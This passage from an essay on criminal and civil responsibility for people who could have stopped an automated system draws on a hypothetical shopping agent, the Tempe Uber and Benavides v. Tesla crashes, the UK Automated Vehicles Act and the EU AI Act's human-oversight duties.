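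Dana's case raises a different problem for the same definition. She made a willed bodily movement when she switched the agent on in the spring, but none on Tuesday. Suppose the 600 mugs were counterfeit, and that it is a crime to buy counterfeit goods knowingly. Dana knew nothing about counterfeits when she switched the agent on. If she opened the notice on Tuesday and recognised them, she learned of them only after her act. Criminal courts usually require the act and the knowledge to coincide.

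English judges faced a similar difficulty in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* in the late 1960s. A man stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and for a while refused to move it. Two of the three judges held that leaving the car there was a continuing act, which became an assault once he knew it was on the policeman's foot and chose not to move it. The third thought the man had done nothing after the car came to rest.

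The majority's reasoning comes close to the capacity view, since it treated an event as part of the driver's own action when he could have ended it. But he was sitting in the car and had driven it onto the foot himself. Dana's situation would be fairly similar if the agent kept buying counterfeit mugs for weeks after she found out. It is less similar if she only failed to cancel a single order that the software had already chosen.

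American law has a closer parallel in its treatment of possession. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft statute that many states have drawn on, possessing something counts as an act if the person knew she controlled it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it. So an unused power to end a situation is enough for an act, as long as the person knew about the situation. Dana had that power for ten minutes on Tuesday but lacked the awareness. The drafters also needed a special rule to count possession as an act, because having something in a drawer isn't a bodily movement.

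If nothing Dana did counts as an act, a prosecutor can rely on her omission. Under the Model Penal Code, as in most criminal law, liability for an omission requires a legal duty and the physical ability to perform it. A promise to her business partner to monitor orders might create such a duty if it was part of a contract, but having a cancel button would not.

### Three ways of treating a person who could have taken over

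In Tempe, the woman in the driver's seat was a safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but it did not operate while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver braked too late. According to Elish, within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

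In 2019 a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, and the following year prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. A plea bargain is poor evidence of what a court would have decided. But both charges depend on the driver having a duty to watch the road, and neither requires treating her as the one driving. Endangerment is arguably the better fit, because her inattention exposed the pedestrian to a risk that Uber's software also helped create.

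In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury held a driver 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent. In 2019 the driver, who had Autopilot switched on, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that a couple were standing beside, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages.

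The jurors evidently thought that the driver's power to brake did not excuse Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the company should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and done more to keep their attention. The verdict is some evidence against the prediction that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, although one jury can't refute it. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, so he did more than fail to intervene, and Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible.

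Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat may be able to brake and still be immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives. The Act applies only to vehicles that the authorities have approved as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a human monitoring them. The immunity covers the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take over but isn't controlling the vehicle, while the vehicle drives itself. A company that the government has authorised answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives.

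Her immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed, which must be long enough for someone who wasn't watching the road. She also keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as making sure the car is insured. Compensation is a separate matter. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself.

The safety driver in Tempe and a British user-in-charge could both stop a car by pressing a pedal. The law treats them very differently because the safety driver had to watch the road and the user-in-charge does not. If the power to intervene made the driving hers, Parliament would be excusing the user-in-charge for something she had done. It makes more sense to think that she isn't driving, and that she has no duty to supervise the car until it asks for her help.

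The three approaches would also lead to different results for Dana. If her partner reasoned as the Tempe authorities did, he would ask only whether she was watching her phone. A jury like the one in Florida might divide the loss between Dana and the company that sold her an agent with no limit on quantities. Under a rule like the British one, she could ignore the notices unless the agent asked her to decide, but only if an independent body had first established that the agent could buy stock safely without her.

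### A legal duty to provide a stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them, a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of policing, so the article wouldn't apply to an agent that buys mugs. Among other things, the overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

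Besides being able to stop the system, the overseer must, as far as is appropriate to the case, be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse a decision. She must also be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone like Dana's nephew, who knew only to press "cancel" if the screen turned red, would not meet these requirements.

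These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't make the system's actions the overseer's own, or make her responsible for every harm she could have prevented. But each organisation will have someone whose job is to stop the system, and she will be easy to identify when it fails. If people judge her as participants judged the nurse, they will blame her about as much whether the system was well or badly designed. Her employer could protect her by recording how many decisions she had to check, how long she had for each, and which warnings she received, so that investigators could see whether she had a real chance to intervene.
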